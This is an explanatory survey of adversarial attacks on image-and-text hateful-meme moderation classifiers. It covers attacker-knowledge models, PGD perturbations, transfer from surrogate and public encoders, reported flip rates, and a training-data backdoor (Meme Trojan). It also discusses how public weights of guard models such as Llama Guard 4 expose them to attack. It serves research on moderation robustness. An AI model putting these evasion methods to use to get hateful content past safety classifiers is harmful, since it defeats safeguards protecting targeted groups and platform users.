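# Attacks on image-and-text content moderation by adversaries with partial knowledge

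## How image-and-text moderation classifiers work and how they are scored

Social media platforms receive more posts than people can check by hand, so they use software to find the ones that break their rules. Some of those posts are memes, which are images with a short text printed over them. A multimodal classifier labels such a post from its image and text together, and like other neural networks it is vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in its input. Someone who wants a hateful meme to stay online can alter the picture or the wording so that people still understand it but the classifier labels it harmless. This is easiest for an attacker with an exact copy of the classifier. Outsiders rarely have one, but they may have partial knowledge, such as the training data or one publicly available component. Researchers have mostly used hateful memes to study how much damage partial knowledge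 allows, and the answer depends on how the classifiers work and how researchers count their mistakes.

### From picture file to label

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a collapsed cake with the words "My baking career starts today" printed across the top. The platform receives only pixels, so it first extracts the caption with optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images. A tokenizer splits the caption into words and word fragments, and a text encoder turns these into lists of numbers called text features. An image encoder likewise turns the photograph into image features. A fusion step combines the two sets of features, and a final layer converts the result into one score for "hateful" and one for "benign". The classifier assigns the label with the higher score, which should be "benign" for the cake.

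The hateful meaning of a meme can come from the combination of its image and text. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives a mild example: the sentence "love the way you smell today" and a picture of a skunk are each harmless, but together they make an insult. A model given only the picture or only the sentence cannot distinguish the insult from a compliment.

Some experiments skip the OCR step. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) supplied the caption to its classifiers as ready-made text. *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) ran Google's OCR service on every image, including altered ones, so a misread word could change the label as it would in a working system. Smudging the printed letters can corrupt the text features only when the experiment runs OCR on the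 altered image.

### What the image encoder produces

Older classifiers use either grid features or region features. Grid features come from a convolutional network such as ResNet-152, whose later layers produce a coarse map in which each cell describes one area of the image. The classifier takes this map, or its average, as input. These networks are light enough that developers usually train them with the rest of the classifier, so their weights differ from those of any public copy.

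Region features come from an object detector, typically Faster R-CNN. One part of the detector computes a map of the image, a second proposes rectangles that may contain an object, and a third adjusts the rectangles and names their contents. A filter then removes duplicates. For each remaining rectangle, the system keeps the list of numbers that the detector computed just before naming the object, so the cake photograph might yield one list for the cake, one for the plate and one for the table. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) introduced this approach, with a detector trained on Visual Genome, a collection of labelled images. Aggarwal and colleagues used a detector of this type to extract 36 regions per meme.

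The choice matters for security because, as Evtimov and colleagues explain, detectors often take too much computation to train along with the classifier, so developers download a public one and leave it unchanged. An attacker can download the same file. The extra computation may not even improve accuracy. *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering* (Jiang, Misra and colleagues, 2020) reports that grid features matched the accuracy of region features and ran more than ten times faster, though it tested questions about images, not memes.

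More recent systems mostly build on CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Its developers trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet so that a picture and its own caption produce similar lists of numbers. *MemeCLIP* (Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2024) keeps both encoders frozen and trains only small layers on top. These layers have to adapt CLIP to memes, which often pair a picture with words that don't describe it, unlike the captions CLIP learned from. *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) trains only about 350,000 parameters, compared with 151 million in CLIP itself. Classifiers built on a frozen CLIP therefore have the same weakness as those built on a frozen object detector, because most of the classifier is a public file.

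CLIP is still used in 2026, for instance in *DARC-CLIP* (2026), but it now competes with large multimodal models, which generate text in response to an image and text. In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) attached a small classifier to such a model and reached 82.1% accuracy on Kiela and colleagues' dataset, while the best CLIP-based classifier in their comparison reached 78.8%.

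### How the two halves combine

In late fusion, as Kiela and colleagues use the term, an image classifier and a text classifier each produce a score, and the system averages them. Middle fusion combines the image and text features before scoring, for example by joining the two lists of numbers end to end and passing the result through a small neural network. Early fusion feeds word tokens and image features into one large multimodal transformer, such as VisualBERT or UNITER, which relates individual words to individual parts of the picture from its first layers onwards.

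Papers use the fusion labels inconsistently. Evtimov and colleagues call end-to-end joining "mid fusion", while Aggarwal and colleagues use "late fusion" for a classifier that does the same thing. Evtimov and colleagues also describe their late-fusion model as averaging features, not scores. Comparisons of fusion types across studies therefore have to be based on what each model computes.

Guo and colleagues averaged CLIP's image and text features and added a single linear layer. This classifier scored 0.49 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme receives a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so it was no better than guessing. One reason may be that a linear layer on an average only adds an image score to a text score, so the skunk contributes the same amount whatever the caption. Multiplying the features avoids this, because the effect of each image feature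 then depends on the matching text feature. *Hate-CLIPper* (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) compared multiplying the features with joining them end to end, using the same frozen CLIP encoders. With one layer before the output, multiplication reached an AUROC of 0.855 and joining reached 0.799. With more layers after the fusion step, joining rose to 0.838, which suggests that a deeper network can learn much of the interaction between image and text.

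The best type overall is less clear. In tests by Kiela and colleagues, the best early-fusion model reached 69.5% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for late fusion. Kumar and Nandakumar concluded that middle fusion suits memes better, but they compared their CLIP-based models with early-fusion models built on older encoders, so part of the gain probably comes from CLIP.

### The datasets

Most of the measurements use four collections of memes. Hateful Memes, from Kiela and colleagues, has 10,000 memes that annotators rebuilt on licensed stock photographs. The construction tool recorded the text, so the dataset's captions contain no OCR errors. Where possible, annotators gave each hateful meme benign counterparts that change only the picture or only the text. These counterparts make up 40% of the test set and lower the score of any model that relies on just the picture or just the text. Hateful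 memes are half of the 1,000-meme test set and, by Aggarwal and colleagues' count, 37.56% of the whole dataset. The competition that followed used another 2,000 test memes. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that these included new counterparts based on VisualBERT's errors.

HarMeme consists of 3,544 real memes about COVID-19, with text extracted by Google's OCR. In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) labelled 1,249 of them (35.2%) very or partially harmful. Aggarwal and colleagues merge the same two categories and list the same training, validation and test sizes, but they give the hateful share as 26.21% and do not explain the difference. The original count is better documented because Pramanick and colleagues break it down by label and split.

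MAMI, a dataset for detecting misogyny, has 10,000 training memes and 1,000 test memes, and half of each set is misogynous. In *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022) transcribed the memes' text with Google Cloud Vision. PrideMM, which Shah and colleagues released with MemeCLIP, contains 5,063 images about the LGBTQ+ movement, 49.03% of them hateful. Its text also comes from Google's OCR, with symbols, links and non-English characters removed.

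Trained annotators who relabelled the Hateful Memes test set agreed with the official labels 84.7% of the time, so measuring a classifier against 100% accuracy overstates how far it falls short of human performance.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image or text meant to alter the classifier's answer while leaving the post understandable to people. For images, researchers often limit it with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may differ from the original. Evtimov and colleagues set ε to 0.1, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change, so an attack may alter all of them.

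A small ε is only a proxy for the real requirement, which is that the message survives. Scattered black and white specks exceed any small ε because they push the affected pixels to one end of the scale, yet the meme stays readable. Pixel limits don't apply to text changes, so Evtimov and colleagues limit those by edit distance, a measure of how many characters differ. Their heaviest text changes have no limit and leave nothing a person could read. The paper includes these changes as an upper bound and says that they break the requirement. Like Aggarwal and colleagues, Evtimov and colleagues require a genuine attack to preserve the meaning, but neither paper describes a test in which readers confirmed that it did.

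### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a classifier labels 100 memes, 30 of them hateful.

| | Labelled hateful | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Benign memes | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

It gets 80 right, so its accuracy is 80%. Precision for the hateful class is the share of memes labelled hateful that really are hateful, 15 of 20 or 0.75. Recall is the share of hateful memes that the classifier catches, 15 of 30 or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives an equivalent form that is easier to work with:

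F1 = 2 × correct / (predicted + actual)

F1 is 2 × 15 / (20 + 30) = 0.60 for the hateful class and 2 × 65 / (80 + 70) = 0.87 for the benign class. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.73, or 73.3 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. It is lower than the accuracy because the 30 hateful memes count as much as the 70 benign ones.

Some papers use "macro F1" for a different quantity, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, each averaged across classes. That version gives 74.6 here, a small difference, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that the gap can reach 50 points. Fersini and colleagues state that they average the two F1 scores, but not every paper makes clear which version it uses.

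Macro-F1 also depends on the mix of memes in the test set. If the example had twice as many benign memes and the classifier made errors on them at the same rate, false alarms would rise from 5 to 10 and the F1 for hateful memes would fall from 0.60 to 0.55, although the classifier had not changed. The average also doesn't show which class has the lower score, so *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends class-by-class results. This distinction matters in moderation because a missed hateful meme is a success for someone trying to spread it, while a false alarm removes a harmless post.

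The flip rate measures an attack more directly. It is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong under attack:

flip rate = (correct before and wrong after) / (correct before)

If an attack causes the classifier to mislabel 12 of the 80 memes above that it had labelled correctly, the flip rate is 15%. The 20 memes it had already mislabelled are not counted. Evtimov and colleagues' classifiers labelled only about 59% to 63% of the unaltered test memes correctly, so the flip rate excludes more than a third of the memes in their experiments.

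A macro-F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless classifier would get. Suppose a classifier gives every meme the label of the larger class, whose share of the test set is p. For that class, the correct share is p, the predicted share is 1 and the actual share is p, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). F1 for the smaller class is 0 because none of its memes are labeled correctly, so macro-F1, the average over the two classes, is p/(1 + p). A coin toss gets a higher macro-F1 when p is below about 0.81. It labels half of each class correctly on average, so a class with share q gets an expected F1 of about q/(q + ½).

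| Hateful share of the test set | Always the majority label | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| 35.2% | 39.3 | 48.9 |
| 26.21% | 42.5 | 47.0 |

Pramanick and colleagues report a majority-label baseline of 39.30 for HarMeme, which matches the formula and their count of harmful memes. The baseline is 42.5 only if the 26.21% share of harmful memes is correct.

On a balanced test set, therefore, a classifier that scores 50 does no better than a coin toss. A score near 33 can mean that the classifier now gives nearly every meme the same label. Its accuracy is then still about 50%, so the lower score is not necessarily worse than chance. Some classifiers start close to these levels. Before any attack, the best of Aggarwal and colleagues' three models scored 63.5 on Hateful Memes, 13.5 points above the coin-toss level.

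## What the attacker may know

The drop in a classifier's scores under attack depends partly on what the attacker knows about the classifier. In papers on meme classifiers, "partial knowledge" can mean having the whole training set or knowing only that the classifier reads both text and images. Anyone comparing these papers' results first has to check what information the attacker had in each experiment.

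### Four things to know about a classifier

Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as a list of components. An early list comes from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, who studied malicious PDF files that slip past detection software. The standard version has four items, which Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, write as θ = (D, X, f, w):

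- D is the training data, the labelled examples from which the model learned.
- X is the feature representation, the way the system turns an input into numbers.
- f is the learning algorithm, meaning the type of model and the objective that training minimises.
- w is the set of trained parameters, chiefly the model's weights.

For the classifier that received the cake meme, D would be a collection of labelled memes. X would cover the OCR step and the two encoders, and f would cover the fusion step, the final layer and the loss function.

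In neural networks, X and w are hard to separate because the encoder that produces the features has trained weights too. Biggio and Roli treat the pixels as the features when a network takes images directly as input. For a classifier built on a frozen public encoder, the encoder's output is a more useful choice of features, since the developer fixes the encoder before training the rest. An attacker who downloads the same encoder then knows the image features exactly and part of w.

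The labels "white-box" and "gray-box" don't specify exactly what an attacker has. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves "white-box" for full knowledge, including the training data. Its taxonomy classifies an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data as gray-box, though that attacker can still compute every gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the score. Evtimov and colleagues therefore call an attacker with the architecture and weights a full-access attacker, without mentioning the training data. Their definition is more useful for attacks on a trained classifier because the gradients are computed from the weights.

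### Surrogate data and surrogate learners

An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate model, design the perturbation on it, and hope that the perturbation transfers to the target. In the limited-knowledge scenario of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker knows the feature representation and the type of classifier, but not the training data or the trained model. The attacker collects new examples from a similar source, trains a classifier of the same type on them, and optimises the attack against it. Biggio and Roli call this an attack with surrogate data, or an attack with a surrogate learner if the attacker must also choose the type of classifier without knowing it.

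A hat in their notation marks a component that the attacker has had to replace with an approximation:

| Setting | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | D | X | f | w |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | D̂ | X | f | ŵ |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | D̂ | X | f̂ | ŵ |
| "Zero" knowledge | D̂ | X̂ | f̂ | ŵ |

Attacks in the two limited settings can fail for different reasons. With surrogate data, the attacker's model may have learned from memes about other subjects, so it may separate hateful from benign memes differently than the target does. A surrogate learner also differs from the target in design. For instance, it might concatenate image and text features while the target multiplies them. To partly account for such errors, Biggio and colleagues added a term to their attack that steers altered samples towards regions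 with many known benign examples, because the surrogate's estimates are more reliable there than in regions with little data.

An attacker who has a component may still be unable to make full use of it. Biggio and Roli also use the term "surrogate-learner attack" for cases where the attacker knows the algorithm but can't practically optimise against it. A similar problem arises with region features, because the object detector discards duplicate rectangles and gradients can't pass through that step. Evtimov and colleagues had to split even their full-access attack on such models into two stages, and they say stronger attacks probably exist.

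The table puts "zero" in quotation marks because, as Biggio and Roli point out, an attacker always knows what the classifier is for, and so roughly what kind of data went into it. The attacker must also have some idea of which changes could affect the classifier's output. Adding code that never runs, for example, will not fool a malware detector that judges programs by their behaviour. With images, the attacker at least knows that the input consists of pixels.

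### What the attacker can change

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes knowing about a feature from being able to alter it. Its FAIL model is named for Features, Algorithms, Instances and Leverage. The first three cover what the attacker knows about the features, the learning algorithm and the training examples, while leverage is the set of features the attacker can modify. For example, a malware detector may use a program's reputation score, which the program's author can neither see nor directly edit.

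To measure how much each kind of knowledge matters, Suciu and colleagues ran an existing attack against a classifier of handwritten digits, with 100 attempts per setting. With full knowledge, 80% of the attempts succeeded. They then took away one kind of knowledge at a time and recorded how often the attack fooled the attacker's own surrogate model and how often it fooled the target.

| What the attacker lacked | Success on the surrogate | Success on the target |
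|---|---|---|
| The outer part of each image (32% of the features) | 67% | 3% |
| A larger outer part (62% of the features) | 86% | 7% |
| The exact architecture (surrogate one hidden layer short) | 99% | 10% |
| 30% of the training examples | 93% | 18% |

In every row, results on the surrogate greatly overstated the attack's success on the target. Hiding the features reduced success the most, though the difference between 3% and 7% is too small to interpret with 100 attempts. When the researchers instead discarded the attacker's changes to part of the image, success on the target also fell sharply, except when the attacker could still modify 62% of the image.

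These percentages come from one attack on small pictures of digits and don't apply to memes, where the uploader can see the whole image. The nearest equivalent of a hidden feature would be information from outside the meme, such as the posting account's history, if a platform used it. The benchmark classifiers use only the image and its text.

An attacker has almost complete control over a meme's image, since they supply it and can change any pixel, but less direct control over its text. If the platform reads the caption by OCR, the attacker can't send text straight to the text encoder, and any change in wording has to survive being printed in the image and read back. Evtimov and colleagues edited the caption string directly, so their text attacks assume more control than such a system would allow. The assumption is more realistic where a post has a separate text field.

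Some attackers can insert altered examples into the training data but don't control the model's design or training settings. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied such an attacker in *Meme Trojan*. They added a small mark resembling punctuation to 1% of the training memes, about 85 of the 8,500 in Hateful Memes, so that the trained classifier would label hateful memes with that mark as non-hateful. When software extracted the text, the mark worked in 83% to 97% of attempts on Hateful Memes, depending on the classifier, and in 48% to 67% on MAMI and HarMeme. Wang and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the model. But it is a backdoor attack, which NIST notes requires control of both training and test data, so its success rates don't measure what an attacker could do to a classifier trained on unaltered data.

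### The five adversaries of Evtimov and colleagues

Evtimov and colleagues studied five kinds of attacker on Hateful Memes classifiers. Comparing them is the clearest available test of how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker.

The full-access attacker has the exact architecture and weights. This is the worst case for the platform, and the paper uses it as an upper bound on the damage. The dataset-access attacker has the data that trained the classifier but doesn't know which model the platform uses, so it trains a similar multimodal model and attacks that. The feature-extractor attacker has the public object detector that supplies the classifier's image features, but not the rest of the classifier or the dataset.

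The last two attackers have none of the system's components. A technically skilled attacker can still download ordinary image classifiers. Evtimov and colleagues used five of them together, reasoning that a change that disturbs several networks may also disturb an unknown one. An unskilled attacker has no model to guide the change and can only add noise or make similar alterations. Across these adversaries, image changes flipped between about 5% and 98% of the originally correct answers.

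The paper doesn't use the four-item list, but its descriptions fit it fairly well:

| Adversary | Training data | Feature representation | Learning algorithm | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Not needed | Known | Known | Known |
| Dataset access | Known | Approximated by a surrogate | Approximated by a surrogate | Approximated by a surrogate |
| Feature-extractor access | Unknown | Known for images | Unknown | Known for the extractor only |
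| Skilled, no access | Unknown | Guessed from public image models | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unskilled, no access | Unknown | Only that the input has an image and text | Unknown | Unknown |

The dataset-access attacker uses a surrogate learner with the real data. This matches neither of Biggio and Roli's limited-knowledge settings, since both assume the attacker has to collect substitute data. Results for dataset access may therefore overstate what someone could do with memes gathered from the web, especially if the platform's training set is private.

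Evtimov and colleagues describe the attacker with dataset access as strictly more powerful than the one with the feature extractor. On the four items, neither attacker's knowledge includes all of the other's, since each lacks what the other has. It is easier to accept their practical argument that a platform can keep its training data private but can't withdraw a detector that anyone has been able to download for years.

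The feature-extractor attack also needs a second image that would reverse the meme's label if it replaced the original, though the table doesn't show this requirement. The attacker imitates the second image's features. Hateful Memes supplies such images through its benign counterparts, and the researchers found a suitable match for 483 of the test memes. An attacker outside the benchmark would have to choose the second image unaided, which these experiments did not test.

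### Queries to the target

None of these attackers may submit trial posts to the classifier and see how it responds. The full-access attacker does not need to, because it can run an identical copy privately. The other four must choose a perturbation without testing it on the target, which makes them weaker in this respect than the usual black-box attacker, who knows almost nothing about the model but can query it.

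Researchers have classified query access in different ways. Biggio and colleagues listed feedback from the classifier as a fifth kind of knowledge, next to the training set, the features, the algorithm and the trained model. Biggio and Roli left feedback out of their four items, though they allow for it when the attacker builds a surrogate. NIST lists query access as a capability, alongside control over training data, test data and source code. It makes sense to treat query access as a separate dimension because it varies independently of the four items. A paying customer may be able to query a classifier while knowing nothing about its design. Someone with a leaked copy of the training data may still have no way to test posts against the classifier.

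An attacker who can query the target can run a collection of memes through it and train the surrogate on the outputs, so that the surrogate learns the target's mistakes as well as its correct decisions. Some attacks need no surrogate and search for a harmful perturbation by tracking how the target's outputs change. Even a single query shows whether a finished perturbation works. In the digit experiments, without queries, the attacker whose surrogate was one layer short would have believed that 99% of the attempts had succeeded, when only 10% had.

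How much an attacker learns from a query also depends on the response. An attacker who sees a confidence score can tell whether a change helped even a little, but one who sees only a label can't tell until the label changes. Ordinary users of a social network learn even less, because they see only whether a post stays up. A removal may follow a user's report or a moderator's decision, and a post that stays up may be awaiting review.

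### Two meanings of "partial knowledge"

Aggarwal and colleagues also say that their attacks rely on partial knowledge, citing Evtimov and colleagues for the idea. But Aggarwal's team assumes only that the attacker knows the classifier uses text tokens and image pixels. The attacker doesn't have the training data, the feature extractor or any other component. The team describes its nine types of attack as independent of the model and feasible for people with little technical expertise.

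Biggio and Roli would say this attacker has zero knowledge, since they note that even a zero-knowledge attacker knows that an image input consists of pixels. This attacker is also close to the unskilled attacker with no access on the scale of Evtimov and colleagues. Both choose a change in advance and apply it without computing a gradient or using a surrogate model.

The match isn't exact, because Evtimov and colleagues represent the unskilled attacker in their image tests by random noise alone, while some of the changes that Aggarwal and colleagues made draw on a general idea of how moderation works. Blurring the printed words makes sense only to someone who suspects that the platform uses OCR. Adding the word "LOVE" borrows from earlier research in which a strongly positive word misled text classifiers. These are guesses about a class of systems, and anyone who reads about the subject could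 make them.

"Partial knowledge" describes two different kinds of experiment. Evtimov and colleagues give an attacker the dataset or the detector and measure how much a real component of the system helps. Aggarwal and colleagues instead test how well classifiers perform on memes distorted with standard image tools, which aren't tailored to those classifiers. A modest drop in macro-F1 in the second experiment doesn't mean a classifier is safe from an attacker who has part of it.

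### Public components in current systems

Many recent classifiers add privately trained layers to a public model, so outsiders can know the public part in detail but little about the rest. If a platform used GatedCLIP's design with its own data, for example, an attacker could download nearly all the weights. The attacker could then make one image's features resemble another's, but couldn't calculate which change would lower the hateful score most, because the private layers determine which features count as evidence of hate.

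If the developer fine-tunes the encoder, which means continuing its training on new data, the public copy no longer produces the target's exact features. An attacker can still use the copy as a surrogate, but how well it works depends on how far the private training moved the weights, which an outsider can't see. Knowing the name of the base model therefore helps an attacker more when the developer has kept the encoder frozen.

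The same reasoning applies to guard models, which are vision-language models trained to label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, a downloadable guard model with 12 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics processor. According to the page, the model uses early fusion, cuts images into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels, and shares its vision encoder with two of Meta's general models, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. If an operator runs the published weights unchanged, any outsider has full access to the model. If the operator fine-tunes them privately, anyone who learns which model was used still has its architecture and starting weights.

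Guard models also have a prompt, which the four-item list doesn't obviously cover. Llama Guard 4's prompt describes the categories of content to look for, and Meta lets operators replace the default descriptions with their own. An attacker who has the right weights could therefore still have the wrong descriptions. Meta designed the model to check users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies, so a platform that used it on memes would probably want to rewrite the descriptions.

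Some moderation companies have named the public model their product is built on. Hive (2024), which sells moderation software to other businesses, announced that it had fine-tuned its Moderation 11B model from Llama 3.2 11B Vision Instruct, a model with downloadable weights. Hive used its own classifier data in the training and didn't release that data with the announcement. Of the items on the four-item list, a reader of the announcement knew the type of model and its initial weights, but not the training data or the final weights. Hive didn't state in the announcement whether fine-tuning had changed the vision encoder, so outsiders couldn't tell from it whether they had the exact image features.

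In its later documentation, Hive describes its vision-language model as trained on proprietary data but no longer names a base model, so it is unclear whether the current version still builds on Llama. Hive also says the model processes billions of images a month. Customers with a positive credit balance can send it images and text through a rate-limited API, even if they know nothing about its design.

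Platforms themselves tend to disclose less about their classifiers. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) says that the company started from an open-source model that analyses what images depict, and later made its own detection system open source. It does not name the original model. The system differs considerably from a meme classifier because it examines only images and a person reviews its matches, but it shows that a large platform has built a safety tool on a public model. The feature-extractor attack of Evtimov and colleagues would apply directly if a live classifier used a public encoder with its weights unchanged, but neither Discord's page nor Hive's says that one does.

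Large platforms can also build their own encoders. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that combines an in-house image encoder with an open-source text encoder from the SigLIP family and trains on about 890 million images from the site. Both sizes of image encoder that Pinterest considered outperformed leading open-source vision models for this purpose. Pinterest built the system for search and recommendation, and the paper doesn't specify whether moderation uses it. If a moderation classifier used this design, an outsider could download the original text encoder but would need a surrogate for the image encoder, and gradient-based attacks are easiest to carry out on images.

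## Image attacks designed on a substitute model

To compute gradients, an attacker needs the target model or a substitute, such as a surrogate trained on the same memes or a public image encoder. The algorithm is much the same in each case, so success depends largely on how similarly the substitute and the target respond to pixel changes.

### Projected gradient descent

Most of the attacks in this section use projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in small steps while keeping it within the perturbation budget. Evtimov and colleagues write the problem as:

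minimise L(f(x′)) subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and f is whatever model the attacker can run. The loss L is small when f outputs the label the attacker wants, which for a hateful meme is "benign".

At each step, the attacker uses the gradient to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the loss, then moves the pixels in that direction by an amount that depends on the step size α:

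next image = Proj(current image − α × gradient)

The projection, Proj, returns any pixel that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value. Evtimov and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and α to 0.05. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel that starts at 0.50 may end anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. A common version of PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves the pixel by exactly 0.05. Three brightening steps would take it to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, and the projection would bring the last value back to 0.60. Pixels must also stay within the displayable range, so one that starts at 0.97 can't go above 1.

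The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step because it changes with the image. It can be worth taking more steps after the substitute's label has flipped. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) explain in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that images the substitute misclassifies with high confidence are more likely to fool another model than images that barely cross the substitute's decision boundary.

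### When a perturbation transfers

Demontis and colleagues also derived a simple formula for transfer. They treat the target's loss for the correct label, which the attacker wants to raise, as a linear function of the pixel values for images close to the original. A perturbation δ then raises the loss by about δ · g, where g is the gradient of the target's loss. The attacker doesn't know g and has only the surrogate's gradient, ĝ.

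Suppose the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, called its ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The best attack on the surrogate is then a step of length ε in the direction of ĝ. That step raises the target's loss by about:

ε‖g‖cosθ

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access the gradients are identical, so cosθ is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖g‖. Under this approximation, no other perturbation of the same length raises the loss more. If the gradients are at right angles, the attack has no effect on the target. If the angle is wider than that, the target becomes more confident in the correct answer.

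Suppose an image has only two pixels, the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and ε is 0.1. An attacker with full access changes the pixels by 0.06 and 0.08, and the target's loss rises by 0.5. A surrogate with the gradient (2, 0) responds only to the first pixel, so an attacker who relies on it changes that pixel by 0.1 and leaves the other alone. The target's loss then rises by 0.3. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 0.6, so the formula also gives 0.1 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

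Whether the attack succeeds depends on the starting loss. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, a two-class classifier changes its answer when the loss passes 0.69. From a starting loss of 0.40, an attack with full access raises the loss to 0.90, and one using the surrogate raises it to 0.70, just enough to succeed. With a surrogate whose cosine is 0.5, the loss would reach only 0.65 and the attack would fail.

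Demontis and colleagues identify three factors that affect transfer:

- **The size of the target's gradient.** A target with large gradients is easier to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Stronger regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, tends to make the gradients smaller.
- **The alignment of the two gradients.** This is cosθ, and it allows direct comparisons between surrogates for the same target.
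- **The variability of the surrogate's loss.** If training the surrogate on a different sample of similar data would change its loss substantially, the attack may exploit a quirk of that one model that the target doesn't share.

They tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. Simpler surrogates typically worked better because their loss varied less. The surrogate closest in design to the target is therefore not necessarily the best, since a complex copy may have more quirks that the target doesn't share.

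The formula also helps explain why random noise is a weak attack. In an image with n pixel values, the cosine between a random direction and the target's gradient is typically around 1/√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 0.003, so very little of the noise changes the image in the direction of the gradient.

The approximation is most reliable for small perturbations and smooth models. It can't predict a flip rate for a deep network at ε = 0.1, especially when the attack takes many steps and the gradients change along the way. The cosine is also specific to the ℓ2 budget. When the budget instead limits the change to each pixel, as in the meme experiments, the best single step depends only on the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so transfer depends on whether those signs match the target's on the most influential pixels.

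### The experiments on hateful memes

Evtimov and colleagues attacked six Hateful Memes classifiers, three with grid features and three with region features. Before any attack, the classifiers' accuracy was about 59% to 63%. In every image attack, they kept the text fixed and used the same budget. They averaged the flip rates over the three models of each type.

| Attacker | Source of the gradients | Aim of the perturbation | Flip rate |
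|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, grid features | The target | The opposite label | 98% |
| Full access, region features | The target, in two stages | The opposite label | 24% |
| Dataset access | A similar classifier trained on the same data | The opposite label | 44% |
| Feature-extractor access | The public object detector | The features of a matched meme | 45% |
| Skilled, no access | Five public image classifiers | The features of a matched image, or any features unlike the original's | 12–17% |
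| Unskilled, no access | None | None (random noise) | 5–8% |

An attacker with dataset access but none of the target's weights still flipped 44% of correct answers, though this is less than half the rate that full access achieved on grid-feature models. Since the budget was the same, most of this loss would, according to the formula, come from imperfect alignment between the surrogate's gradients and the target's.

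The attacker with the feature extractor has no classifier, and so no label to aim for, which is why it imitates another meme. For a hateful meme with image x, the attacker takes the image y from a benign meme with the same text and minimises:

‖f(x′) − f(y)‖₂

Here f is the feature map the object detector computes before it proposes any rectangles. If the altered image produced the same map as y, every later step in the detector would also give the same result, and the classifier would receive the same inputs as it does for the benign meme. The same method can make a benign meme resemble its hateful counterpart.

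Even a perfect imitation wouldn't flip the classifier's answer on every meme, because the classifier may mislabel the counterpart. If it labelled 60% of these memes correctly and its errors within each pair were independent, perfect imitation would flip only 60% of the correct answers. The limit could be lower, since Evtimov and colleagues say the classifiers depend heavily on text, which is identical within a pair. Compared with that limit, 45% is a strong result for an attacker who knows nothing about how the classifier uses the features.

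The 44% and 45% results come from different types of classifier and different sets of memes, since the extractor result covers only the 483 test memes with a matched counterpart. Their similarity therefore doesn't mean that the dataset and the extractor are equally useful.

The skilled attacker uses an ensemble of ResNet-152, ResNeXt-50, Inception-v3, VGG-16 and DenseNet, and averages their gradients. One version of the attack moves the image's features as far as possible from their original values, while the other moves them towards the features of a matched image. Flip rates were 12% to 17% across both types of meme classifier. The public networks had learned to recognise ordinary objects, so a change that disrupts their features does not necessarily affect the features a meme classifier associates with hate.

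Gaussian noise of the same magnitude flipped 5% to 8% of the correct answers. Noise is a useful baseline because some correct answers are so uncertain that almost any disturbance reverses them. The flip rate was roughly 4 to 12 percentage points higher with the ensemble than with noise, and more than 35 points higher with the dataset.

All these figures combine hateful memes reclassified as benign with benign memes reclassified as hateful, without giving a separate rate for each. The budget of ε = 0.1 was also more than three times the 8/255 that many later studies use, and a smaller budget would probably produce fewer flips.

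### Why full access reached only 24% on region features

On region-feature models, the attack with full access did worse than the attack with access to only the extractor, because the researchers had to use a weaker method. Gradients can't pass through non-max suppression, the step that discards the detector's duplicate rectangles, because it either keeps a rectangle or removes it. Small changes to the pixels can also produce quite different rectangles, which makes gradient descent unstable.

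Evtimov and colleagues first looked for a single list of features that, when added to the meme's ordinary region features, would make the classifier give the wrong label. They then altered the image so that the detector would produce this list for every rectangle it proposed.

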